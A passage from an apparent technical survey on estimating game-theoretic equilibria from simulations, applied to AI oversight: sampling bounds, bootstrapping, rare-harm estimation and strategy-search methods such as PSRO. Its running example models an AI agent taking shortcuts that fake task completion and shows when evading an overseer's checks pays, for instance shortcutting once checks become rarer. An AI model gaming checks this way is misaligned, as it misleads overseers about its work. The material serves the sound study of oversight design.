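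Regression is more promising for numerical features of the environment. In *Learning Parameterized Families of Games*, Gatchel and Wiedenbeck (2023) trained a single neural network to predict the payoff from each deviation, given the other players' mixed strategy and a parameter such as the number of players. The network was more accurate than existing approaches, which build a separate model for each parameter value, and it needed far less data. They studied large groups of interchangeable players, but in principle the parameter could be an overseer's check rate or a penalty. The analyst could then estimate the value at which the agent's margin falls to zero. The method needs a simulator that can run any profile on request, and they note that payoff records from observation alone are generally not enough.

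*Player reduction* is used when a game has too many players to simulate every profile. If 25 copies of an agent share a team of reviewers who follow a fixed rule, and each copy has three strategies, there are 351 distinct profiles. Hierarchical reduction replaces the copies with four players who control about six each. A change of strategy then moves about six copies at once, but regret measures the gain to a single copy. *Deviation-preserving reduction* lets each player control one copy and treats the other 24 as three blocks of eight. The analyst still runs all 25 copies, but needs only 30 profiles. Wellman and colleagues cite financial market models with up to 216 traders in which the error was small compared with the models' own variability. They also warn that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

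### Whose payoffs the numbers are

In the auction, the payoff to count is fairly clear because a bidder wants profit. For an AI agent, the payoff in a cell could be the score its work receives, the reward a training process would give it, or some measure of the agent's own preferences. These measures can differ in sign as well as size.

Suppose an agent completes 70% of its coding tasks when it complies. The shortcut makes every task look complete, but the overseer checks 20% of them and counts any shortcut it finds as a failure. If the payoff is the share of tasks marked complete, complying yields 0.7 and the shortcut 0.8, so the margin for complying is −0.1. If the payoff is instead a training reward that also subtracts 1 for each shortcut found, the same rollouts give the shortcut 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the margin becomes +0.1.

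The right measure depends on the claim. If designers say that training will make shortcuts rarer, the analyst should use the training reward, in line with the minimal definition of an incentive that Agarwal and colleagues use. If the claim is that a company has no reason to deploy a version of the agent that takes shortcuts, the analyst should use the company's payoff, including its costs. A claim about what the agent prefers is harder to test, because simulators don't output preferences and the analyst would have to infer them from behaviour. The analyst must also decide whose payoffs to use for the overseer, since a missed shortcut may be very expensive for a company and make no difference to the employee who reviewed the work.

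In an example from real data, Mammadli and colleagues scored each model by its result in the game and also by a *net gain* that weights the result and the price of running the model equally. Larger models tended to do slightly better on the first measure (a correlation of 0.37 with size) and clearly worse on the second (−0.54). Since the deployer pays for running the model, the second measure helps explain which model a deployer would choose, but it gives no evidence about the models' own incentives.

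*Game of Phones* (2026) estimates a payoff matrix for simulated phone calls between a scammer and a "baiter" who tries to counter the scam, both played by language models. The payoff is the scammer's average gain per turn, which the baiter tries to minimize. This makes the game easy to solve, but it assumes the baiter has no other interests. Averaging per turn also gives the same score to a scammer who gains steadily for five turns and one who gains at the same rate for fifty, though the second does ten times the harm.

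Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number leaves the equilibria unchanged but scales the regret by the same number. The agent's payoffs in the inspection game range from −9 to +1, so its margin of 1.0 at a 20% check rate becomes 0.1 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A tolerance of 0.1 on that scale would be as large as the agent's entire incentive, even though it may seem strict.

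### Models and prompts as strategies

In recent studies, the rows and columns of the matrix represent language models. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2025, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had such agents negotiate how to divide a set of items that each side valued differently. They treated each agent as a *meta-strategy*, a rule that turns the description of a bargaining scenario into a way of negotiating. They estimated a *meta-game*, in which a player's only move is to choose which agent will negotiate. They compared nine language-model variants with agents trained by reinforcement learning and with simple hand-written strategies.

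Smithline and colleagues computed the equilibria of this meta-game, then used them to judge the agents by regret, total value and whether either side would envy the other's share. They measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping, or repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Adding strategic advice to the prompt step by step reduced blatant mistakes.

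The effect of the prompts matters most for oversight. If advice in a prompt changes how well a model bargains, the matrix needs separate rows for the model with and without that advice, and a result for one version doesn't carry over to the other. The equilibria show which agent someone who wants valuable items would choose as a negotiator, but not what the agent itself wants.

Shapira and colleagues worked on a larger scale, simulating about 80,100 games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion among 13 models. They estimated a separate 13-by-13 matrix for each of 28 sets of rules, or "markets", which differ, for example, in whether players may exchange messages. This let them study a regulator who works out which models people would use under each set of rules and then chooses a set.

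In one of the paper's examples, the regulator wants the fairest outcome, and under the best rules Alice receives 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall from 1.00 to 0.976, so the regulator switches to rules that keep fairness at 0.99. Nobody uses the new model under those rules, but Alice now receives 0.52 and Bob 0.46. In some settings, this pattern accounted for up to about three in ten of the cases in which a release helped one side and hurt the other. If an overseer picks a checking rule in a similar way, a new model could change which rule is best even if no agent uses it.

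Each cell behind these results is estimated from fairly few games. If the 80,100 games were spread evenly, each cell would have about 17, and each cell for the persuasion games would have fewer than ten. Mammadli and colleagues found in their own games that the share of model pairs they could tell apart levelled off only at about 150 runs per pairing. That figure doesn't transfer directly to other games, but it suggests that single cells in the larger study are quite uncertain. The broad pattern over more than 50,000 comparisons is more credible than any one example, though the comparisons reuse the same cells, so they are not independent.

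Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested a kind of claim that is common in arguments for oversight, namely that a set of rules makes good behaviour an equilibrium. They took four social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. To these they added four mechanisms:

- repeated play with the same partner
- access to a new partner's record
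- a mediator who can act for the players
- contracts with payments that depend on what each side does

In theory, all four can sustain cooperation as a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a strategy profile that remains an equilibrium from every point play could reach. Tewolde and colleagues then ran six language models in every combination.

Without a mechanism, the models consistently defected. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation, while cooperation from repeated play dropped sharply when partners varied. Results differed widely even though every mechanism had the same theoretical guarantee, which is only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Repeated games typically have uncooperative equilibria as well. Cooperation became more frequent when Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics, so that models with higher payoffs made up a larger share of the population. In most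 of their written reasoning, the models gave their own payoff as at least part of the justification. This is some evidence that the stated payoffs guided their choices, though models don't always explain their behaviour accurately.

### What one cell leaves out

A long task may involve hundreds of actions, and the matrix reduces them to one average payoff for each player. An overseer's payoff of −0.5 could mean a loss of 0.5 in every run or a loss of 50 in one run out of a hundred.

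The average also hides changes during a session. Suppose the check rate in the inspection game falls from 17% to 5% halfway through a session, much as the blocking rate of Anthropic's paid testers did. A shortcut would then be worth −0.7 in the first half and +0.5 in the second. The cell for "always take the shortcut" would show −0.1, so complying throughout would appear slightly better. But an agent that complied in the first half and took shortcuts in the second would average +0.25. Recording payoffs step by step would point the analyst to this strategy.

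The length of a rollout can change the equilibrium too. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) asked whether sellers would choose pricing algorithms that collude by keeping prices high without an explicit agreement. One set of experiments used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. Each of ten strategies combined a type of pre-trained policy with a speed of further learning. They drew 40 samples of policies and simulated their pairings from 100 random starting points.

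They measured payoffs after 10,000 rounds, or roughly three months if prices change every 15 minutes. With equal costs, in one equilibrium both sellers used a fast learner that colludes readily but can be exploited, and their profits were about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. With the same simulator and strategies but only 3,000 rounds, about a month, the equilibria shifted towards policies that resist exploitation from the start, because there was less time to adapt. If the agents under audit also learn during deployment, the rollouts should last as long as a typical deployment, or the analyst should report the margin at several lengths.

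A payoff matrix whose cells cover whole tasks can also misrepresent a rule that randomizes checks within a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the overseer checks each step independently with a probability of 20%. About 11% of tasks (0.8¹⁰) will then contain no check. An analyst who has simulated only "check every step" and "check nothing" might try to represent this rule by mixing the two in proportions of 20 to 80, but then 80% of tasks would contain no check. The step-by-step rule needs its own rollouts because it is a different strategy from the mixture.

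A single cell can pool different situations. Shapira and colleagues average each cell over the size of the stakes and the players' patience. A player who used one model for small deals and another for large ones would be playing a strategy that the matrix doesn't contain, even though the underlying games include both kinds of deal.

Finally, a matrix can make an empty threat look effective. Suppose an overseer threatens to withdraw an agent permanently after a single shortcut. If the agent complies, the withdrawal never happens and the threat doesn't lower the overseer's payoff, so this pair of strategies can be a Nash equilibrium of the matrix. But if the agent does take a shortcut, the overseer might lose more by withdrawing a useful agent than by letting it continue. Wellman and colleagues point out that an empirical game has to represent the order of moves before an analyst can apply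 subgame perfection, and most work in the field uses matrices that leave it out. Analysts can partly fix this by starting some rollouts just after a shortcut is discovered and comparing the overseer's payoff from carrying out the threat with its payoff from backing down.

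## How sampling error affects equilibrium estimates

An equilibrium depends on which of several payoffs is the largest, so a small error in one average can add or remove an equilibrium. In the auction described above, the equilibrium was unique only because bidding 0.3 beat bidding 0.5 by 0.1 when both rivals bid 0.5. Suppose this is the exact difference in expected payoffs, and that payoffs vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20. After 10,000 independent runs of each profile, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.28, almost three times the real difference. In about 36% of such studies, the two averages would be in the wrong order, and everyone bidding 0.5 would appear to be a second equilibrium, which the restricted game doesn't have.

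### False equilibria

Wellman and colleagues call such a profile a *spurious equilibrium*. To see how common spurious equilibria are, they generated 100 random auctions with three bidders, four goods and three strategies. The bidders drew their values from different distributions, so they were not interchangeable and each auction had 27 distinct profiles. The researchers estimated every auction from 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 runs per profile, and counted a profile as an equilibrium if its estimated regret was below a tolerance. They compared the results with equilibria computed from 10,000 runs. There were many spurious equilibria at 100 runs per profile, and they steadily disappeared as the number of runs grew.

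Part of that improvement comes from a stricter test, because the tolerance was a statistical bound that shrinks as the number of runs grows. A profile with moderate regret could therefore pass at 100 runs and fail at 1,000 even if its estimated payoffs stayed the same.

A tolerance lets in some false equilibria, but it keeps the analyst from rejecting real ones because of sampling error. In the inspection game, for example, a committed check rate of exactly 10% leaves the agent indifferent between complying and taking the shortcut, so complying is a best response. In an estimate, the two average payoffs will almost never be equal, and complying will look worse about half the time, however many runs the analyst makes.

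### From payoff errors to regret

How large should the tolerance be? Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, answer this with a theorem about *uniform approximation*. An empirical game is a uniform ε-approximation if every estimated payoff, for every player in every profile, is within ε of its expected value. In that case:

- every equilibrium of the restricted game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game
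- every 2ε-equilibrium of the empirical game is a 4ε-equilibrium of the restricted game

The proof needs only one inequality. Let u be a player's expected payoff and û its estimate, and let the player deviate from profile s to profile s′. At worst, the estimate is ε too high for s′ and ε too low for s, so

û(s′) − û(s) ≤ (u(s′) + ε) − (u(s) − ε) = u(s′) − u(s) + 2ε.

The estimated gain from a deviation therefore exceeds the real gain by at most 2ε. In an equilibrium of the restricted game, no deviation has a positive real gain, so no estimated gain is above 2ε, which proves the first statement. Swapping u and û shows that the real gain exceeds the estimated gain by at most 2ε. A profile whose estimated regret is at most 2ε therefore has a real regret of at most 4ε, which proves the second statement. The argument also covers mixed strategies, because the payoff of a mixed profile is a weighted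 average of the cell payoffs, so its error can't exceed the largest error in any cell.

The first statement is probably more useful for an audit. If an analyst lists every pure profile with an estimated regret of at most 2ε, and the agent complies in all of them, then the restricted game has no pure equilibrium in which the agent takes shortcuts. Mixed profiles are harder to rule out because the approximate mixed equilibria usually form regions, so an analyst can't list them one by one.

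The theorem doesn't cover how good the outcomes are. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that the total payoff in the estimated game's worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from that in the original game's worst equilibrium, even when every payoff is estimated accurately.

### How many runs are enough

To use the theorem, the analyst has to know ε. Hoeffding's inequality provides it for any payoff that lies within a known range. If the range has width c and the analyst averages m independent runs, then

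probability that the average is off by more than ε ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/c²).

That covers one payoff. If the game has K payoffs, the probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most K times as large. Setting this total equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ c² ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²).

If an agent and an overseer each have five strategies, the game has 25 profiles and 50 payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula gives ln(2,000)/0.005, or 1,521 runs per profile and about 38,000 in all. Even with that many runs, an exact equilibrium of the empirical game could still have a regret of 0.1, and the profiles that pass the 2ε test could have a regret of 0.2, a fifth of the payoff range. Reducing the 0.2 to 0.05 would take 16 times as many runs, about 608,000.

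Adding strategies raises the number of runs needed per profile only slowly, because K is inside a logarithm. If each player has 50 strategies instead of five, the number rises from 1,521 to 2,442. But there are 2,500 profiles, so the total is about 6.1 million runs.

The payoff range matters far more, because the number of runs needed grows with its square. In the inspection game, the overseer's payoffs run from −50 to 0. An error of 5% of that range is 2.5, more than twice what the overseer loses by making a check, so an analyst with that margin of error couldn't tell whether the overseer should check a compliant agent. Estimating the payoffs to within 0.1 in a five-by-five game with this range would take about 950,000 runs of every profile.

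Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst about how payoffs are spread over the range. If most outcomes lie close together, *Bennett's inequality* requires fewer runs. With v as the largest variance of any payoff, the condition in Wellman and colleagues' survey is

m ≥ 2 ln(2K/δ) × (c/(3ε) + v/ε²).

In the five-by-five game, a variance of 0.05 reduces the required number of runs per profile from 1,521 to 406. If the variance is 0.25, the maximum for a range of 1, the formula gives 1,622, slightly more than Hoeffding's 1,521.

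An analyst seldom knows the variance beforehand and has to estimate it from the same runs. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) works out how much error this adds. With m runs, the added terms shrink in proportion to 1/m and the main term only in proportion to 1/√m, so the added error becomes a smaller share of the total as the number of runs grows.

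None of these formulas requires payoffs in different profiles to be independent. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues give the example of weather that raises or lowers everyone's payoffs together, and the bound holds as long as the weather is drawn independently for each run. An analyst may therefore run all 25 profiles on the same 1,521 tasks. This usually helps, because a lucky draw of easy tasks then benefits every strategy, and its effect largely cancels when the analyst compares them.

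To avoid multiplying by K, they also tried Rademacher averages, a technique that bounds the errors of all payoffs at once. They calculated that, at 90% confidence, it can do better than Hoeffding's inequality only in games with at least 50 million payoffs.

In practice these bounds are conservative. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues tested them by shrinking the computed ε on 400 random games for which they knew the right answer. With ε at 62.5% of its computed value, the containment still held at least as often as the theory guarantees for the full value. It failed too often only when they halved ε and required confidence above 85%.

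### Errors that don't affect the equilibrium

One reason for the caution is that the theorem uses the largest error anywhere in the matrix, which may be in a cell that hardly matters. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) prove a sharper result for two players that weights each error by how often the opponent uses that column in the estimated equilibrium.

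Suppose the overseer checks 10% of tasks in equilibrium, and the agent's estimated payoffs are off by 0.3 when the overseer checks and by 0.01 when it doesn't. The standard bound on the agent's regret is twice the larger error, or 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The new bound weights each error by how often it applies, which gives 2 × (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.078. If the overseer also had an option it never used in equilibrium, such as withdrawing the agent, errors in the agent's payoffs for that option would add nothing to its regret.

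The direction of an error also matters, because a false equilibrium can arise only if the estimate is too low for some deviation or too high for the equilibrium itself. Lanier and colleagues use this in their tightest bound, which averaged a quarter of the standard bound over 240 test runs. The test conditions were favourable to the new bound, because the estimates came from a method that deliberately leaves unimportant cells inaccurate. If every cell had the same error, the weighting alone would not tighten the bound.

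That version also can't be computed in a real study, since it contains the true payoffs. For practical use, they offer a certificate computed by filling every cell the analyst hasn't simulated with the highest possible payoff. This can't understate the payoff from a deviation, so if the regret is still low, the profile is close to an equilibrium. The certificate becomes informative once the analyst has simulated all deviations from the strategies used in equilibrium. In one of their games with 21 strategies per player, each player mixed two strategies, and simulating 80 of the 441 profiles was enough. In another, each player mixed 12, and it took 360 profiles.

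### Measuring uncertainty after the runs

The analyst can use *bootstrapping* to check how reliable the simulation results are, by drawing new data sets from the original one. If a cell contains 20 recorded payoffs, the analyst draws 20 from them at random, allowing repeats, and takes the new average. Doing this for every cell produces a slightly different game. The analyst repeats the process many times and measures the original equilibrium's regret in each game to see how sensitive the equilibrium is to sampling error.

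Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with an auction small enough to solve exactly, with two bidders, two goods and two strategies. They estimated the game from 20 runs per profile. Bennett's bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that every estimated payoff is within 5.63 of its expected value, which would allow a regret of more than 11. Over 50 bootstrap games, the estimated equilibrium had a median regret of 0.16, and 95% of the values were at most 0.72. Its regret in the exact game was 0.01.

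This was a lucky case, as the survey acknowledges, and with 50 resamples the 95% level depends on just two or three values. Still, the survey cites a 2014 study by Wiedenbeck and colleagues, which found that bootstrapped regret is often well calibrated. But good calibration isn't guaranteed. Areyan Viqueira and colleagues warn that it is easy to construct cases where the bootstrap is far too optimistic, for instance when the payoffs are skewed or contain outliers. Payoffs in oversight are ordinarily like this, because most runs go well and a few go very badly.

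### Getting more from each run

*Control variates* reduce sampling error by correcting for known luck. Suppose half of the tasks an agent will receive are hard, and complying earns 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, so the expected payoff is 0.7. If 60 of the 100 tasks in a sample happen to be hard, the average will probably be near 0.66. The analyst knows that the sample contained 10 percentage points too many hard tasks and that a hard task lowers the payoff by 0.4, so adding 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 restores the right figure. In general,

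adjusted average = average payoff − b × (sample average of the control − its known expected value),

where b is the change in payoff for each unit of the control.

An early application simulated a market for computer parts, and each run took seven hours of processor time. Customer demand caused much of the variation in profits, and adjusting for it reduced the number of runs needed by up to 50%, according to Wellman and colleagues. Halving the number of runs requires a correlation of about 0.7 between the payoff and the variable adjusted for. For a language-model agent, task difficulty is a natural variable to adjust for, provided the analyst knows how common hard tasks are.

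Another way to save runs is to stop estimating payoffs that can no longer matter. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a single agent learns, spreading samples almost evenly is often good enough, whereas games with several players frequently require highly adaptive sampling. *Progressive sampling with pruning*, which Areyan Viqueria and colleagues introduced, works in rounds:

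1. Run every remaining profile the same number of times and compute ε.
2. Drop a player's payoff in a profile if the player's estimated regret there is above 2ε. That profile can't be an equilibrium, and the dropped payoff can't be the best response that rules out another one.
3. Double the number of runs and repeat, until ε is small enough or the budget is gone.

Each round uses up part of the allowed failure probability, so the final guarantee covers all rounds together.

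In the first auction, the profile where everyone bids 0.7 has a regret of 7.9, so the procedure can drop it as soon as ε falls below 3.95. The profile where everyone bids 0.5 has a regret of 0.1, so the procedure cannot drop it until ε is below 0.05, which takes about 6,000 times as many runs. The procedure therefore removes profiles far from equilibrium quickly but needs many more runs to remove those close to it. It is also less effective for mixed equilibria, because a strategy can have high regret in one profile and still belong to a mixture. For these equilibria, it can drop only strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. The inspection game has no such strategy, so the procedure could not drop anything.

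The evidence on how much pruning helps is mixed. In tests on 200 random games, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues found that pruning gave a smaller ε than uniform sampling for the same number of runs when the game had 324 or more payoffs, and a slightly larger ε when it had 8 or 24. Lanier and colleagues, who used only a few runs per profile, found that pruning removed nothing. In their games it began only at the equivalent of about 400 runs per profile, and it removed at most 6% of the payoffs. The two findings are compatible, but an analyst whose rollouts are long agent sessions will probably have too few runs for pruning to remove anything.

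Lanier and colleagues propose a method for small budgets that predicts the payoffs of unsimulated profiles from earlier runs, then simulates the profiles whose payoffs are uncertain and that are heavily used in the estimated equilibrium, along with a few random ones. On two test games with 256 runs in total, it ended with regrets of 0.024 and 0.082 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.091 and 0.222 for minimum-regret-first search. Simulating every profile took 784 runs and gave regrets of 0.036 and 0.045, so skipping profiles did some harm in the second game, where the equilibrium mixes many strategies.

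They also built a game in which an attacker plants instructions in material that language-model agents read, and a defender audits, resets or isolates the agents. The new method reached its lowest regret after simulating one additional profile, while a version that chose profiles at random needed four. There were only 13 profiles to choose from, so this is a modest test.

Choosing runs on the basis of earlier results requires a wider confidence bound, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the analyst fixed m in advance. An analyst who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look convincing is more likely to be misled by chance. Lanier and colleagues therefore use a bound that holds at every stopping point simultaneously. In the five-by-five game with 1,521 runs per profile, their formula widens ε only slightly, from 0.050 to about 0.057.

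### Rare harms

Suppose an overseer can review every task or none. Reviewing lowers its payoff by 0.5 per task. Without review, each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 1 per task and reviewing is better by 0.5. An analyst who simulates 1,000 tasks without review has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing no losses. The analyst would then estimate the expected loss as zero and conclude that not reviewing is better by 0.5.

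The bootstrap makes this worse. It can only redraw outcomes already in the data, so every resample also has a loss of zero, and the analyst reports a false conclusion with no uncertainty. A variance estimated from these runs would also be zero.

If the harm occurred on 0.3% of tasks, a sample of 1,000 would still miss it about 5% of the time. So even when the sample contains no harm, the expected loss could be as high as 3 per task at 95% confidence, and the runs don't settle whether to review. The analyst has to know from some other source that a single failure could cause a loss of 1,000, because the sample contains no failures from which to estimate it.

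The estimate improves only slowly as runs are added. To estimate this one payoff to within 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 7.4 million runs. Bennett's inequality requires about 34,000, but only if the analyst already knows the variance, which depends almost entirely on how often the harm occurs. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) concede that even a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. For such cases they suggest stratified sampling, which oversamples situations where failure is more likely and corrects for the oversampling afterwards.

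Weighting the runs corrects for oversampling. Suppose the harm in the example happens only on tasks that delete stored data, which make up 1% of all tasks, and one in ten of these goes wrong. The analyst could make them half of the sample and give each such run a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A sample of 1,000 runs would include about 50 harms, each contributing 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 to the total loss, so the average loss would again be 1. The standard error would fall from about 1.0 to 0.14.

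This is *importance sampling*, and it works well when failures cluster and the analyst can find the cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for such clusters in simple mathematics problems built from templates. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take 10 million direct runs. On one template, however, about 82% of a model's errors involved the fraction 2/7. An algorithm that learned to draw failure-prone problems more often reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156, though by a factor of only 4 to 16 for another model and template.

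If the sampler concentrates on the wrong cluster, the estimate can be worse than a direct one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that failures the sampler seldom draws get very large weights when they do appear, so the estimate becomes erratic even though the sample contains many failures. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a search for inputs that trigger the rarest behaviours often finds none, and the estimate is then zero.

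*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs without a separate sampler. The method pauses the model at intervals while it writes many responses, groups the unfinished texts, then copies those in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each copy carries a share of the original's weight, so the estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped. For one story prompt, a small model produced toxic text about 1.2 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, direct sampling would miss this behaviour entirely about 84% of the time, while the best version of the new method missed it about 3% of the time.

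The gain in precision was much smaller. Although that version nearly always found the event, its estimate of the event's frequency was only as precise as one from 2.2 times as many direct samples, and its typical error was still larger than the probability itself. Grouping the unfinished texts by their current toxicity did worse than direct sampling.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into a chain of more likely ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those a very long one, and 10% of those an extreme one, the extreme response has a probability of one in 1,000, and the analyst never has to estimate anything rarer than 10%. The method requires an outcome that comes in degrees, as response length does, but an agent may delete a database without giving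 any partial sign beforehand. The probabilities also refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as deployment rates.

All of these methods need to produce the event, or something close to it, at least once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict behaviour that hasn't yet appeared. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour, which may be tiny but is seldom exactly zero. They then track how the largest probability, p, grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory suggests that −ln p should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the largest probability is about 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000, the forecast is about 4.6% among 10,000 and 13% among 100,000.

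Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. The method fits a line to only the ten largest probabilities, so it is sensitive to which queries are in the test set. It also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution.

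To turn such a forecast into a payoff, an analyst needs the overall rate of the behaviour, not just the probability for the worst query. When Jones and colleagues predicted from 1,000 queries how likely a behaviour was to occur at least once in a much larger number, they were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In the example above, an error that large would change the expected loss per task from 1 to either 20 or 0.05, and 0.05 is less than the 0.5 cost of reviewing.

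## Strategies the simulation did not include

More runs bring the empirical game closer to the restricted game, but they provide no information about strategies outside it. For example, an analyst might simulate rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but include only rock and paper. Both players choosing paper is then a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game, because neither gains by switching to rock. In the full game, a player who switches to scissors gains 1. The analyst would still estimate the regret as zero after ten million runs of the four included profiles.

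The same problem arises in any game. The largest gain among a few deviations can't exceed the largest gain among all of them, so regret in the restricted game is a lower bound on regret in the simulated game. The sampling bounds discussed above limit only the distance between an estimate and this lower bound, so the true regret may be much higher.

### Regret as the analyst adds strategies

If regret fell steadily as the analyst added strategies, it would be reasonable to stop once it levelled off. Wellman and colleagues reproduce a small game, devised by Jordan, Schvartzman and Wellman in 2010, in which it doesn't. Both players have the same four strategies, and each cell shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

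| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Play 2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Play 3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Play 4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst starts with strategy 1 alone. Both players earn 1, and either could earn 4 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret is 3. With strategy 2 added, both play strategy 2 in equilibrium, and either could earn 6 instead of 2 by switching to strategy 4, so the regret is 4. With strategy 3 added, the switch would earn 8 instead of 3, so the regret is 5. The regret falls to 0 only when the analyst adds strategy 4.

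An analyst who had only the first three strategies couldn't calculate these figures, because each depends on strategy 4. Measured against only the included strategies, regret is zero at every stage. Even someone who knew that the sequence began 3, 4, 5 would have no reason to expect 0 next. The final zero also assumes that there are no other strategies. If the simulator allowed a fifth strategy that earned 10 against strategy 4, the last regret would be 6.

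The order in which an analyst explores strategies matters a lot here. The best response to strategy 1 is strategy 4, so an analyst who added best responses would reach the equilibrium at the second step.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

*Double oracle* is an algorithm that explores in this way. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in 2003 for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but it can be applied more widely:

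1. Start with a few strategies for each player and estimate their payoffs.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. For each player, search all possible strategies for a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy.
4. If either player gains from its best response, add the new strategy, simulate the new profiles and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The "oracle" is whatever procedure carries out step 3. If the oracle is exact and sampling error is negligible, the final profile is an equilibrium of the whole simulated game, because the algorithm has checked it against every strategy. Step 3 means reading down a column in a four-by-four table, but nobody can search every strategy in a simulated market or a game such as Go.

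*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) replace the exact search with machine learning. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, start with a single policy that acts at random. In each round they train a new neural network for each player by reinforcement learning, then simulate it against the policies found so far. Because the other players' strategies stay fixed during training, the learner faces an ordinary single-player problem, and any reinforcement-learning method can train it. Simpler searches can also serve as oracles, such as the local search in the routing study by Wellman, Kim and Duong.

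PSRO works in games far too large for an exact search, but it loses the guarantee that an exact search provides. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) explains that its oracles return a strategy that performs well but is not provably the best. When PSRO stops, we know only that a particular training method, with a particular budget, found no improvement.

### Choosing what to train against

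PSRO also leaves open which opponents a new policy trains against. Lanctot and colleagues call the rule that chooses this training target a *meta-strategy solver*. Three older methods turn out to be special cases, and the last row of the table is a new rule that they proposed:

| Training target | Method |
|---|---|
| An equilibrium of the restricted game | double oracle |
| The opponent's most recent strategy | self-play |
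| An equal mixture of all strategies so far | fictitious play |
| A mixture that gives every strategy some minimum probability | projected replicator dynamics |

A new policy trained against an equilibrium often faces only one or two strategies. Lanctot and colleagues argue that a policy trained against so few opponents overfits to them and may do badly against others, which is why they proposed the minimum probabilities. According to the survey, Jordan and colleagues found a simple auction in which adding random strategies could be substantially faster than adding best responses to the equilibrium.

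Another possible target is the *minimum-regret constrained profile*, the profile with the lowest regret in the full game among those the included strategies can form. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, point out that its regret never rises when the analyst adds a strategy, because the earlier profiles are all still available. Its regret is zero exactly when the included strategies can form an equilibrium of the full game. In the four-by-four game, the best profile is for both players to choose strategy 1 until strategy 4 is added, so the regret sequence is 3, 3, 3, 0. This shows more accurately than 3, 4, 5, 0 that adding strategies 2 and 3 neither helped nor did harm.

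This profile is hard to find because the analyst must compute a best response in the full game for every candidate. It isn't always a good training target either. *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) reports that the profile may hardly change after the analyst adds a new strategy to the set, so the next rounds keep producing similar strategies. According to the survey, a compromise between this profile and the equilibrium performed more reliably across games.

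An analyst who wants to know which method explores best has to measure them all in the same way. Wang, Ma and Wellman show how a comparison can go wrong with a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **Play B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Play C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

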